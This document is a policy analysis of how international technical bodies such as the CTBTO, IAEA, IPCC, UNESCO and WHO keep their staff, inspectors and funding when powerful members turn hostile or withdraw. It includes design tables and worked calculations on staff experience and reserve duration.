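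This legal basis has unexpectedly helped the commission keep its members, because a state belongs by signing the treaty, whether or not it has ratified. When Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023, it said it was matching the United States, which had signed but never ratified. Russia remained a signatory, so it kept its seat, and it said it would continue to operate its monitoring stations. If membership had required ratification, the commission would have excluded the United States and China from the start and lost Russia in 2023.

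American policy then became less predictable. In October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, although his energy secretary soon said that the tests would not involve nuclear explosions. In February 2026 an American official accused China of a secret test in June 2020. Robert Floyd, who heads the secretariat, replied that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time. In November 2026 he told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that he was alarmed when states considered resuming tests.

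The technical work continued through most of this. In 2025 the secretariat certified a new station in China, sent technicians to two others there, and recertified an American station after changes to its equipment. The United States was among the 13 countries that gave money or help beyond their dues that year. In 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in a practice inspection in Namibia, according to Kommersant. It was the first full exercise of this kind since 2014.

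Money is the weak point. By the end of 2025 members had paid about 84 per cent of that year's dues, down from around 94 or 95 per cent at the end of 2024. They also froze the budget for 2026 and 2027, with no allowance for inflation. The published total does not show which governments were behind. Many instruments are old, and CTBTO warns that it cannot keep running equipment past its useful life. The commission's advisers are concerned that the freeze will affect the upkeep of the stations, and the European Union's diplomatic service, EEAS, shares that concern. A network like this could deteriorate for years while its membership stayed at 187.

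The arrangement has also protected measurement and data exchange, which have survived for almost three decades, better than inspection. Inspectors rehearsed their work in the Namibian exercise, but they cannot visit the site of a suspected test until the treaty is in force.

It is unclear how much the secretariat has contributed to the monitoring network's survival. The network has withstood legal setbacks and hostile statements, but no major power has yet tried to close it, and Russia aimed its withdrawal at the United States, not at the network. Governments also want the data to learn about their rivals' behaviour, and some use the stations for tsunami warnings. The secretariat signed agreements on these warnings with Cuba and Peru in 2025. Even so, 30 years is a long time for a provisional body, and it is hard to see how a rotating chair could have installed and serviced instruments in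 dozens of countries.

### Choices in designing a secretariat

Governments that will pay for a secretariat's staff may still refuse to let them set an agenda, so the secretariat's designers usually have to negotiate for each feature separately. Knowing which failure each feature prevents helps them do this.

| Choice | Failure it guards against | A reasonable minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Staff have time only to organise meetings | Enough specialists to keep the main task going if one member recalls its people |
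| Powers of initiative | Work stalls because no government asks for a meeting | Fixed meeting dates and a right to put technical items on the agenda |
| Choice of head | One government keeps the post empty | The current head stays until a successor starts; members vote if they cannot agree |
| Host country and agreement | The host's new leader refuses visas, taxes equipment or closes the office | A binding agreement on visas, taxes and immunities, with a long notice period |
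| Operational tasks | Members would hardly notice if the staff stopped work | A database, instrument network or testing service that members use regularly |

If the budget covers only a few staff, operational tasks should come first. Five people who maintain a database that every laboratory uses are harder to do without than fifteen who arrange conferences. A large staff does not guarantee that a secretariat will act. The WTO employs several hundred people, but they had no strategy for saving the Appellate Body.

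The power to act on its own initiative is usually the most contentious item. NATO's secretary general chairs the alliance's main council and organises its summits, so he could rearrange a meeting at short notice. Few governments would give a technical secretariat that much control, but they may accept a narrower rule that staff must convene the members if joint tests or inspections fall below an agreed number. The staff would then be following an instruction that all members had approved, so no government could fairly accuse them of provoking a dispute.

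The timing of the secretariat head's term matters, as well as who holds the post. According to New Era's *Floyd reappointed as CTBTO executive secretary*, members have extended Floyd's term through 2029. He should still be in his post when the next American president takes office in January of that year, so members will not have to agree on a successor during the transition. When several senior terms end in the same month, as they did at the OSCE, a hostile government can block all the new appointments at once. Staggered terms add no expense and leave it only one post to block at a time.

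The host country should have politics that are unlikely to disrupt the work, and specialists should want to live there. CARICOM's trouble filling posts in Georgetown shows that a good location can deteriorate. If the secretariat has equipment in other countries, it needs agreements with them too. The test-ban commission's agreements cover taxes and customs duties, the kind of obstacle that slowed the American neutrino project. Only 42 of its 89 host countries have such an agreement in force, so in the others its staff rely more on the goodwill of whoever is in office. The staff sent 350 shipments to 63 host countries in 2025, and a new customs minister could make many of these much slower.

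The WTO's judges needed independence from its director-general, and a technical body's testers or inspectors need similar protection from a head who may want to please an important member. But this separation also left nobody at the WTO in a position to defend the Appellate Body. One solution is to let the technical staff decide what the measurements show, while a single head remains responsible for the budget, relations with governments and responding when a member threatens to leave.

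### Self-serving officials and provoked governments

Critics of strong secretariats argue that the staff mostly serve their own interests. *Will international organizations survive*, from the free-market think tank ECAEF, argues that where no dominant country is in control, bureaucracies often take over and generate hollow projects to justify their existence. The inactive organisations in Gray's data suggest that this criticism is partly right.

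Expansion is not always a sign of self-interest. Dijkstra and Debre (2022), in *The Death of Major International Organizations*, point out that UN officials were central in developing peacekeeping, which the UN Charter did not foresee. Officials also cannot keep an organisation open against its members' wishes. The International Refugee Organization helped people displaced by the Second World War. Governments shut it once they thought the need had passed, and its secretariat could not stop them. A designer can reduce the risk of pointless work by requiring members to renew each project separately, while the core task continues by default. Outside auditors also help, and the test-ban commission has appointed Kenya's auditor-general to check its accounts for 2026 and 2027.

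Human Rights Watch's *Multilateralism under threat* (2019) warned that the heads of multilateral bodies might compromise their mandates in the name of protecting their organisations. In a technical body, staff could do this by dropping an awkward test or delaying a result until after an election. That would do more harm than good, because other members value the organisation mainly for results they can trust.

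A secretariat may also provoke a government whose membership it needs to keep. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, senior OSCE officials and Poland, which then chaired the organisation, denounced Moscow. Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, thought this appropriate but a departure from the organisation's usual caution. Russia responded in kind, and the wider antagonism obstructed normal business. Russia might well have been hostile anyway, since it was fighting a war that most other members opposed. But technical staff can usually avoid having to choose whether to condemn a government. When Floyd answered the American accusation against China, he reported what the instruments had recorded and left governments to judge each other's conduct.

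NATO's handling of Trump raises a more serious objection. NATO officials, whom no American had elected, worked with the president's own subordinates to limit his influence over policy. In *Survival Politics*, Schuette uses the title phrase for the unprecedented strategies that senior officials resort to when they believe their organisation's existence is at stake. Such measures may succeed, and many people will be glad that these did, but they also give a new leader good reason to distrust international staff. They also override the voters' choice, which is what critics object to when they call durable cooperation undemocratic.

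Global Policy's *Stronger Europe, Stronger Multilateralism* recommended stronger secretariats before Trump's second term, so that officials could stand up for their organisations. The advice is sound for technical bodies if the staff act in the open. They can publish what a member would lose by leaving, brief its legislators, offer reforms and recruit other laboratories. They should not help a government's employees hide the work from their own minister, because an exchange that survives only through secrecy is likely to end when the minister finds out.

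## Keeping inspectors and their knowledge: the International Atomic Energy Agency

Technical staff can more easily deal openly with a hostile government if it cannot dismiss them or stop their pay. Staff insulation means rules that keep governments from appointing, instructing, paying or dismissing technical staff at will. The IAEA is a hard test of such rules because some of the governments it inspects have something to hide. Its inspectors belong to the Department of Safeguards, which worked at more than 1,300 nuclear sites and other locations in 188 countries in 2022. These figures come from *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2024), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

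### The legal chain behind an inspection

An inspector's right to enter a nuclear plant rests on several documents. The IAEA's statute, which opened for signature in 1956, authorises the agency to run safeguards, but it does not by itself open a country's whole nuclear programme to inspection. Outside the projects it assists, the agency applies safeguards when states ask it to.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, turned that request into a duty for most of the world. Every party without nuclear weapons must conclude a safeguards agreement with the agency that covers all its nuclear material. The agreement gives inspectors the right to visit declared sites and check the material there.

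Such an agreement works much better for declared material than for hidden material. After a secret weapons programme was discovered in Iraq in 1991, the agency developed the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. In 2022, 134 countries had both agreements in force. According to GAO, the agency could conclude for 74 of them that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. For the other 60, and for the 46 countries without the protocol, it could reach that conclusion only about the declared material.

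Membership of the agency and the duty to accept inspections are separate. A government can leave the agency by written notice, but its safeguards agreement continues. North Korea left in 1994 and had to renounce the NPT as well to escape its agreement. Designers of other inspectorates could copy this separation, since it stops a new leader from ending inspections just by leaving the organisation.

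The statute also limits the director general's discretion over awkward findings. Inspectors report a breach to the director general, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors. The Board must report any breach it finds to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. However, the agency cannot force a plant to admit inspectors. It can withdraw its assistance or suspend a member's privileges, but anything stronger is up to governments.

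### What a government can do to an inspector

The Board appoints the director general for four years, with the approval of the General Conference of all member states. The director general appoints the rest of the staff. The statute makes competence and integrity the main criteria, but it also asks for "due regard" to members' contributions and to wide geographical recruitment. Governments therefore have a legitimate reason to lobby for their own nationals, though many have little success. The IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025) counts nationals of only 108 of the 180 member states in regular professional posts.

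IAEA staff may not seek or receive instructions from anyone outside the agency. Under staff regulations issued in 1959, new staff swear an oath to follow this rule in front of the director general. Member states promise not to try to influence staff. The Board sets the terms for pay and dismissal, so no single government can cut an inspector's salary. These rules protect staff much better from one government than from the membership as a whole, because the Board makes most of its decisions by simple majority.

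This protection has a large gap. Under the statute, the agency only has to consult a state before sending it a particular inspector. The model safeguards agreement that most countries follow requires the state's consent, so in practice, as Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) notes, the inspected state approves its own inspectors. The director general proposes a name, with the person's nationality and qualifications, and the state has thirty days to answer. If the state refuses, or later withdraws its consent, the agency has to propose someone else, though the director general may take repeated refusals to the Board if they hinder inspections.

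Iran used this right in September 2023, when it withdrew its approval of several inspectors. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said that Iran had effectively removed about a third of the most experienced inspectors assigned to the country. They kept their jobs, salaries and legal protection in Vienna, but some of those who knew Iran's enrichment plants best could no longer inspect them.

States have real reasons for wanting a veto over inspectors, including fear of espionage and the need to protect industrial secrets. An inspection agreement can narrow the veto, for example by having states approve a large pool of inspectors in advance and giving each state a fixed number of refusals a year. The secretariat could also publish how often each state refuses inspectors, so that other members notice when one starts to remove experienced people.

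### The seven-year limit

The statute requires the agency to keep its permanent staff to a minimum, and the agency has based its rotation policy on that requirement. "Rotation" at the IAEA means leaving the agency, not moving between offices as it does at most international bodies. According to the IAEA's *Professional staff*, a first contract typically lasts three years and total service normally ends after seven.

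Exceptions are common, especially among safeguards staff. The fullest account is a management review by the UN Joint Inspection Unit (2012). The director general can grant long-term contracts, renewable until retirement, if an essential function needs continuity or the agency has another compelling reason. A panel considers candidates twice a year, and about 20 to 25 people receive these contracts each time. Successive directors general have informally kept the share of long-term staff below 40 per cent. In November 2011, however, 54 per cent of the 419 professionals in the Department of Safeguards had long-term contracts, compared with 18 per cent in the departments for nuclear energy, science, safety and technical cooperation.

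The limit has some clear benefits. It brings in people who have recently worked in laboratories and power stations, and sends trained people home, where they can help their countries meet their safeguards duties. It also makes room for new skills and for nationals of more countries, which may be why most of the government representatives the review team met wanted to keep it. However, most of the staff who answered the team's survey wanted to abolish or reform it.

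Their objections were partly about job security, but staff departures also harm the agency's work. The UN Joint Inspection Unit heard of key people leaving without briefing their successors or telling them where to find important documents, which in some cases had seriously disrupted work and hurt the agency's reputation with its partners. The agency calculated that employing two people in succession for seven years each saves €76,000 compared with employing one person for fourteen, or about €5,400 a year per post. That saving is too small to be worthwhile if the second person needs a year or two to become good at the job.

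The limit also leaves staff less insulated from their governments, a problem the written rules do not address. An inspector who must leave after seven years will need another employer, and for a nuclear specialist that may well be a government laboratory or ministry at home. That prospect can make an inspector reluctant to offend the government, even if it gives no instructions. Long-term contracts reduce this pressure but make staff more dependent on the director general, who decides who gets one. The review team heard of two equally competent people whom the agency needed. One stayed and the other left, and nobody gave a convincing reason. Published criteria and written decisions would make it harder for a director general to reward compliant staff with long-term contracts.

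### Turnover, vacancies and training

In June 2025 the agency had 1,335 regular professional posts, of which 199 were vacant, up from 144 two years earlier. The IAEA attributes the rise to budget constraints that delayed recruitment. Over those two years 249 people left and 175 joined, so roughly 11 per cent of professional staff left each year.

The agency expects 360 of its 1,136 professionals to leave in the next seven years, 277 through retirement and 83 because they are on their last fixed-term contract. Total turnover will probably be far higher, since about 870 people would leave at the recent rate. The 360 excludes resignations and people who will reach the seven-year limit but have not yet begun their final contract. Among those who will reach retirement age between 2025 and 2027, 30 work in safeguards.

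A 2005 review by the US Government Accountability Office warned that 38 of the agency's 75 senior safeguards inspectors and managers were due to retire within five years, including several experts on uranium enrichment. Fewer than one in ten applicants for inspector posts in 2004 were well qualified. Hiring took six months on average and often began only after the post was empty, so the person leaving could not train the newcomer. One senior post analysing environmental samples took more than two years to fill.

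New inspectors then have to learn the job. IAEA's *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* (2025), a vacancy notice, specifies a six-month course from March to August 2026. Agency officials told GAO in 2005 that inspectors, technicians and engineers usually needed one to two years to become fully capable. In 2011 the agency took about 15 weeks to draft a vacancy notice and another 23 weeks to go from advertisement to appointment. If recruitment is still that slow, hiring a new inspector and putting them through the course takes well over a year.

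### How contract length changes average experience

A simplified example shows how much experience the limit removes. Suppose a department always has 419 professionals, everyone joins with no agency experience, and nobody leaves early. Under a strict seven-year limit, their length of service is spread evenly from zero to seven years, so average experience is 7 ÷ 2 = 3.5 years.

Now suppose that some staff receive long-term contracts after seven years and stay until they have served 21. Their experience ranges from 7 to 21 years and averages 14. If they make up 54 per cent of the department, as long-term staff did in 2011, the department's average experience is 0.46 × 3.5 + 0.54 × 14, or about 9.2 years.

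| Contract rule | Average experience | New staff needed each year | Share of staff in their first two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leaves after 7 years | 3.5 years | 60 | 29% |
| 54% have long-term contracts | 9.2 years | 28 | 13% |
| Everyone stays for 21 years | 10.5 years | 20 | 10% |

The mixed system keeps most of the experience of a career service while bringing in 28 new people a year instead of 20. Under the strict limit, more than a quarter of the department may still be learning the job at any time. Real averages will differ, because people resign, retire early or arrive with years of relevant experience. But the comparison suggests that a technical body can keep a limit for most recruits if it exempts enough of them. In 2012, the organisations that oversee the test-ban treaty and the ban on chemical weapons allowed no exceptions to their staff rotation rules, so they had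 to rely much more on good records.

### Iraq, 1998 to 2002

Inspectors' experience matters most when a government shuts them out, because nobody can then gain more on site. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave the agency sweeping powers to find and dismantle Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, and a special team in Vienna took on the work. The team's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and could not use those powers again until November 2002. In between, agency inspectors made only brief annual visits to check declared material under Iraq's ordinary safeguards agreement.

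The agency's Iraq team kept its archive and a core of staff during the break in inspections, and they went on analysing what earlier inspections had found. When inspectors returned, they already knew which buildings, machines and scientists to ask about. In March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's head, told the Security Council that they had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites and found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. American investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion came to much the same conclusion.

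Continuity probably made the inspectors faster and more confident, but they also had unusually strong access, with the Security Council's backing and an American army gathering nearby. The four-year gap was fairly short. In the simplified department, 43 per cent of the staff would remain after four years under the strict limit and 74 per cent under the mixed system. An accurate finding also did not determine what governments did, since the invasion began less than two weeks after ElBaradei's report.

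### North Korea after 2009

The agency had good reason to preserve what it had learned in North Korea. Its inspections there began in 1992, and samples from equipment suggested that the country had separated plutonium for longer, and in larger quantities, than it had declared. North Korea restricted inspections in 1993 and never let the agency resolve the discrepancy, according to GAO. From 1994, inspectors could only confirm that certain facilities stayed frozen. In December 2002, the government expelled them and removed the agency's cameras and seals. Inspectors returned in 2007 to monitor a new shutdown and had to leave again in April 2009.

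For years afterwards, agency staff followed the programme mainly through satellite images and published information. In August 2017 the agency formed a North Korea team in the Department of Safeguards to improve this monitoring and keep inspection plans and equipment ready in case inspectors could return.

By then more than eight years had passed, longer than a normal tour of service. Under a strict seven-year limit, nobody who had worked in the department in 2009 would have been left to join the team. Under the mixed system, about half of those staff would have remained, falling to around 15 per cent by 2026. An inspectorate that expects a long absence therefore has to record its staff's knowledge in files and build it into training before they leave. It would also do better to form the dedicated team in the first year of a break, rather than the ninth.

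Preparation could not replace measurements. Satellite images can show construction or signs that a reactor is running, but they cannot show how much plutonium or enriched uranium is inside a building. The agency applied no safeguards in North Korea in 2022, so it could not draw any conclusion about the country's nuclear material.

### Iran from 2018 to late 2026

The agency already had specialised staff for Iran when the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal in May 2018. To prepare for verifying the deal, it had planned to move 18 experienced inspectors from other divisions to its Iran Task Force, and estimated that it needed about $10 million a year in extra funding, according to GAO (2016). Inspections continued after the American withdrawal because they were based on Iran's own agreements with the agency. A vacancy notice, IAEA's *Safeguards Operations Associate (G6)* (2025), still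 lists a separate Office for Verification in Iran, so the specialised staff had outlasted American participation by about seven years.

The inspectors' access in Iran shrank in stages. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and in 2022 it removed many of the agency's cameras. Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants until June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran has not let the agency into the bombed facilities since.

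The main loss was continuity of knowledge, the inspectors' term for an unbroken record of where nuclear material is and what has happened to it. The agency last estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that inspectors should normally verify such material every month. By mid-November 2026 they had missed about 17 checks in a row.

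A second war began in February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader. Diplomacy then briefly seemed likely to reopen the sites. In June the two sides signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that inspectors would return. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported that Grossi was still urging Iran in October to grant access, which he called its legal obligation. Iran replied in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities.

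A shortage of inspectors was not what limited inspections in Iran. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* on 19 November that the United States, Britain, France and Germany had told the agency's Board that inspectors had "been ready to return for a long time now". The only inspections in Iran in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station.

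If Iran readmits inspectors, experienced staff should be able to resume work quickly at plants they know. They could weigh and sample whatever uranium they found, but if the total fell short of the last verified figure, they might be unable to tell whether the missing material lay under rubble or had gone somewhere else. They have no earlier knowledge to draw on at a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran told the agency about the plant shortly before the 2025 war, and inspectors were due to see it on the day the strikes began. The agency still doesn't know exactly where it is.

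Ukraine's government, by contrast, wanted the inspectors there in 2022. Despite the Russian invasion, agency staff made 24 safeguards missions that year, travelling by car or on charter flights, while unattended cameras monitored some of the material. According to GAO, the agency could still conclude that Ukraine's declared material had remained in peaceful use, though it could not rule out undeclared activity. War obstructed inspections in both countries, but skilled staff and good instruments were far more useful where the state consented to their presence.

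### Experts whom governments pay

Associated Press reported that the United States had offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, and that Iran, in its letters to the agency, also stressed that nobody should disclose or misuse the information it provides. Whether or not Iran is using this concern as an excuse, an inspectorate is easier to accuse of leaking if rival governments pay some of the people who handle its data.

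In 2022, voluntary contributions from governments paid the salaries of 35 "cost-free experts" in the safeguards programme, specialists whom the agency could not find among its staff or afford from its regular budget. These experts serve for one to seven years. Governments also funded 24 junior professional officers in the programme, usually on two-year posts. These people helped to analyse nuclear fuel cycles, evaluate data and train staff.

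GAO reports that the agency pays inspectors' salaries and the cost of inspections only from its regular budget of assessed contributions, because voluntary funding may stop. A new leader therefore cannot remove inspectors by cancelling a donation. The specialists who support the inspections are less well protected, though.

Dependence on American support is the largest risk. By 2022 the United States had taken on 105 of the agency's 410 requests to governments for safeguards help, three times as many as the European Commission, which came next. Other governments supply services that would also be hard to replace quickly. Germany trains inspectors to work in enrichment plants, and two Australian laboratories analyse environmental samples.

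When a government stops paying for an expert, the agency can lose knowledge that nobody else there has. Donors also influence which work gets done, because the agency considers governments' interests and resources when deciding whom to ask for help. A problem that no donor cares about may wait. GAO found in 2005 that hiring for some sensitive jobs, such as analysing satellite images, might need the approval of the candidate's own government even when the agency was the employer.

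Yet refusing such help would have drawbacks too, partly because the agency's own rules exclude some good people. In 2003 the agency asked the United States for an expert with rare skills in analysing environmental samples, but would not hire him because he was 62, its mandatory retirement age at the time. The United States instead employed him as a part-time consultant to the agency, at a higher cost.

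A sensible compromise is to use government-paid experts for development work and temporary peaks in demand, but never to make one of them the only person who can do an essential task. Each could work alongside a regular employee who would take over if the funding stopped. If the agency keeps renewing the same position, the work has probably become permanent, and the regular budget should pay for it. Spreading the support among more governments also helps, and Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and Norway have set up support programmes since 2021.

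The rule that protects inspectors from donors also makes their number depend on the regular budget, which members have barely allowed to grow beyond inflation since the 1980s. Japan's new plant for making reactor fuel from recycled plutonium and uranium will alone need eight or nine more inspectors, in a regional division that had about 80. A designer who copies the rule has to make sure that members will pay for enough inspectors.

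## Securing the money

The IAEA allows only assessed contributions to fund inspections, but this rule protects the inspectors only if members pay what they owe. Every form of funding can fail, and a secretariat gets much less warning with some forms than with others.

### How each form of funding fails

Assessed contributions help secure funding because they tend to stay in a national budget until somebody takes them out. A government can still refuse to pay, and although the organisation can often suspend that government's vote, the debt is hard to collect.

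The UN climate convention is funded by both assessed and voluntary contributions. According to UNFCCC, the convention's secretariat, the core budget of €74.1 million for 2024–25, which members pay by assessment, was fully funded by the end of 2025. A separate fund for projects, which relies on voluntary contributions, had received only 60 per cent of its €215.6 million. This difference was not due to assessment alone, because the United States had stopped paying its usual share of about 22 per cent of the core budget, and Michael Bloomberg and other philanthropists had promised to cover the shortfall, as Carbon Brief reported.

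Voluntary contributions can stop immediately. Many are also earmarked, meaning the donor specifies what the money is for. Some of the climate convention's projects received all the funding requested for them, while others received none. A donor can therefore steer an organisation without instructing it, since staff soon learn which proposals attract money. A new leader in a donor country can change the work in the same way, and the organisation cannot use money earmarked for one project to rescue another.

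WHO moved a long way in this direction. When it began in 1948, it was funded entirely by assessed contributions, according to The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper. By 2020–21, assessed contributions made up only 16 per cent of its approved budget, and voluntary contributions went only to outcomes that donors had specified.

Support in kind is the hardest to see in the accounts. The American space agency NASA held the contract for the unit that supported the IPCC's working group on cutting emissions. In early 2025 it ended the contract and abolished the post of chief scientist, whose holder co-chaired the group. The IPCC normally splits such units between the home countries of the two co-chairs, and the other part of this one was in Malaysia. The IPCC's *Trust Fund Programme and Budget* (2025) added about 905,000 Swiss francs for the Malaysian part, from contributions that five governments had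 earmarked for it. One of the five was the United States, which had contributed in 2023 and 2024, so its money was still available after its policy changed.

A parent body can withdraw help too. The World Meteorological Organization used to provide some of the panel's administrative services for free. From 2026 the panel has to pay CHF 300,000 a year for them, about 8 per cent of its total contributions in 2025.

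### How long a reserve lasts

An organisation can measure its exposure to one payer by calculating how long its reserve could cover the loss of that payer's money. If the payer supplies a share *s* of annual spending *B* and nobody replaces it, a reserve *R* lasts *R*/(*sB*) years.

Suppose a network of laboratories spends $10 million a year, gets 30 per cent of that from one government, and has $6 million in reserve. If the government stops paying, the reserve can cover the missing $3 million a year for two years. If the government had supplied only 15 per cent, the reserve would last four years.

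The rule assumes that the budget balanced before the payer left and that spending then stays the same. If the network was already running a deficit of *D* a year, the reserve lasts only *R*/(*sB* + *D*) years. With a deficit of $1 million a year, the reserve lasts 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 years instead of two.

### The climate panel's trust fund

The IPCC's trust fund pays mainly for people from developing countries to attend its meetings. Preliminary accounts in the IPCC's *Fundraising for the IPCC Trust Fund* (2026) show that the fund received CHF 3.8 million in 2025 and spent CHF 6.9 million, so its balance fell from CHF 17.8 million to CHF 14.7 million.

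The secretariat projects that the fund will be empty by the end of 2028 if contributions and plans stay as they are. The last American contribution was CHF 1.445 million in 2024, about 21 per cent of what the fund spent in 2025. Dividing the reserve of CHF 14.7 million by that contribution, as the simple rule does, gives about ten years, but this leaves out the deficit the fund already had in 2024, while the United States was still paying. At the 2025 rate of loss, CHF 3.1 million a year, the reserve would last less than five years. Planned spending is also higher in the next few years, as the panel prepares its main reports.

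The secretariat also modelled two levels of cuts. Under the milder one, most author meetings would move online and the panel would translate only the summaries of its reports. Under the severe one, every meeting from 2027 would be online, and the panel would stop editing, translating and printing its reports.

| Spending plan for 2026–29 | Total spending (CHF) | Balance at the end of 2029 if contributions stay at 3.8 million a year | Yearly contributions needed to keep a reserve of 5 million |
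|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 32.9 million | Empty by the end of 2028 | 5.8 million |
| Significant cuts | 26.2 million | 3.7 million | 4.1 million |
| Severe cuts | 17.4 million | 12.5 million | 1.9 million |

The CHF 5 million reserve in the last column is what the secretariat expects an orderly closure to cost. If the United States had kept paying at its 2024 level, the fund could have carried out its full plans without running out of money, but it would have had only about CHF 2.8 million at the end of 2029, less than the reserve.

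The IPCC's accounts suggest that the American cut is only part of the history of its funding shortfall, although *An IPCC funding crisis threatens the Asia-Pacific*, from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, treats it as the clear immediate cause. Recorded contributions fell from CHF 8.8 million in 2023 to 5.3 million in 2024, even though the American contribution rose slightly. Most of the fall came from the European Union, whose recorded contribution dropped from CHF 3.1 million to about 40,000. The EU's contributions have always been uneven, so this was not necessarily a change of policy, but fund managers who watched only the largest contributor would have missed it.

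### Who filled the gap before

The panel had survived a larger American cut. In 2016 the United States gave CHF 1.96 million, or 45 per cent of all contributions, and in 2017 it gave nothing. Total contributions still rose that year, from CHF 4.4 million to 4.6 million. Norway raised its contribution from about CHF 58,000 to 455,000 and Sweden from 80,000 to 393,000. Britain and Switzerland also gave much more, although the British figure included instalments for the next two years.

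In 2018 France promised CHF 4.66 million for 2019 to 2022, or about CHF 1.17 million a year, roughly 60 per cent of what the United States had given in 2016. Denmark also made a multi-year pledge. American contributions resumed in 2018 at a much lower level and passed CHF 1.3 million again in 2021.

Governments have not repeated this rescue. The panel's chair, Jim Skea, has said the missing sum is small enough for a handful of willing governments to cover, but the Lowy Institute found in April 2026 that none had done so. In June, PINA, a Pacific news association, reported that the panel had received 19 per cent of its approved budget for the year. One likely reason is that many governments are now cutting foreign spending at the same time, whereas in 2017 the United States was cutting more or less alone and other donors could respond to one obvious gap.

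Private donors have provided some replacement money. Philanthropies and a group of American universities have helped pay for American authors to travel to the panel's meetings. This keeps experts involved but does not refill the trust fund.

A reserve also helps only if the secretariat is allowed to spend it. In October 2026 the panel's members failed to agree a budget for 2027, partly because some governments thought that some proposals favoured one side in a dispute over when the next reports should appear. Carbon Brief's *How the IPCC narrowly avoided a financial 'precipice'* (2026) quotes Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate, explaining that without an agreed budget the secretariat could not use the money it already had, even for everyday work. Skea had told Inside Climate News in the spring that he felt no "existential angst" about the panel's finances, but by December he was calling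 the situation existential.

Members settled on a partial budget in early December, at a three-day online meeting. More than 30 African countries had warned beforehand about unreliable electricity and internet connections, and a negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten were able to take part. This is a serious drawback of the severe cuts in the table, which would balance the accounts by moving every meeting online.

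If members cannot agree on a new budget, the secretariat should be able to keep spending at the previous year's level. This rule would have prevented the emergency, but it makes it harder for members to force savings, so it might need a time limit of a year or two.

### UNESCO after 2011

A country can stop paying its assessed contributions without leaving an organisation, even when its president wants to pay. In 2011 the United States was responsible for 22 per cent of UNESCO's assessed contributions. That autumn UNESCO admitted Palestine as a full member, and two American laws from the 1990s barred payments to any UN body that did so. The United States stopped paying but remained a member. The Obama administration wanted to keep paying but could not persuade Congress to change the law.

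The American payment for 2011 was due late in the year, so UNESCO had only weeks to adjust, and it suspended projects until January. Qatar and Saudi Arabia were among the governments that gave to an emergency fund, but their gifts did not restore the regular budget. For 2014–15 members approved a budget of $653 million, but UNESCO planned to spend only $507 million, a cut of 22 per cent, which was about the size of the missing American share.

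Because the United States was still a member, UNESCO could not divide the country's dues among the other members. The unpaid bill grew until the United States left at the end of 2018, and stood at more than $600 million when it returned in 2023. Two years later, as Carbon Brief notes, the United States announced that it would leave again.

### The World Health Organization after 2025

WHO had a year's formal notice of the US withdrawal but still lost both voluntary and assessed contributions. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, puts the sudden shortfall at $1.3 billion, or 18 per cent of the previous budget. According to eNCA's *WHO restructures, cuts budget after US withdrawal*, WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. It had planned to spend $6.8 billion in the previous two years. Aid from other countries was also falling, so the US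 withdrawal accounts for only part of the reduction.

WHO took longer to cut posts than to cut its budget. Health Policy Watch reports that staff numbers had fallen 9.4 per cent by December 2025 and would be down by nearly a quarter by mid-2026, about a year and a half after the withdrawal order. WHO also suspended programmes, and member states warned that the loss of staff was weakening its ability to respond to emergencies.

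Unlike UNESCO, WHO could recalculate its dues, because the United States was leaving. It could have asked the remaining members to cover the missing 22 per cent, but that would have raised each member's dues by about 28 per cent (1 ÷ 0.78 ≈ 1.28). Its draft calculations for 2026 instead used what WHO called a "78% model", which apparently left the American share uncollected.

Members did approve a separate 20 per cent increase in dues, worth about $90 million a year. That is $180 million over a two-year budget, or some 14 per cent of the $1.3 billion shortfall. They could act so quickly because they had agreed in 2022 to raise dues in stages to half of the core budget by 2030–31. By February 2026 WHO had found about 85 per cent of the money for its core budget. Its head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told members that without the higher dues the organisation would have been "in a far worse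 situation", as UN News (2026) reported. But the core budget had been reduced, and the money found was only about two-thirds of what WHO had originally planned.

Both organisations cut their planned spending by about a fifth, and neither found donors to replace most of the money it had lost. A designer should therefore expect the organisation to shrink if a large payer leaves. A reserve can give staff time to decide which work to keep, and UNESCO's staff did not have that time in 2011.

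### What protection costs

Capping any one payer's share reduces the loss if that payer leaves, but other members have to pay more or the organisation has to do less. If the network of laboratories lowered its largest payer's share from 30 to 15 per cent, the others would have to raise their combined payments from $7 million to $8.5 million, an increase of 21 per cent. If they refuse, the network could still accept the largest payer's money above the cap, but spend it only on things it can stop buying, such as new equipment or one-off exercises, so that salaries and the core tests never depend on it.

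The cap should apply to private donors as well. The UNFCCC's *Trust Fund for Supplementary Activities* (2026) lists $37.0 million in voluntary contributions between January and August. Bloomberg Philanthropies gave $12.05 million of this, nearly a third, and private foundations together gave about half. Foundations may be more reliable than a government after an election, but they can also change their priorities and have no legal duty to keep giving.

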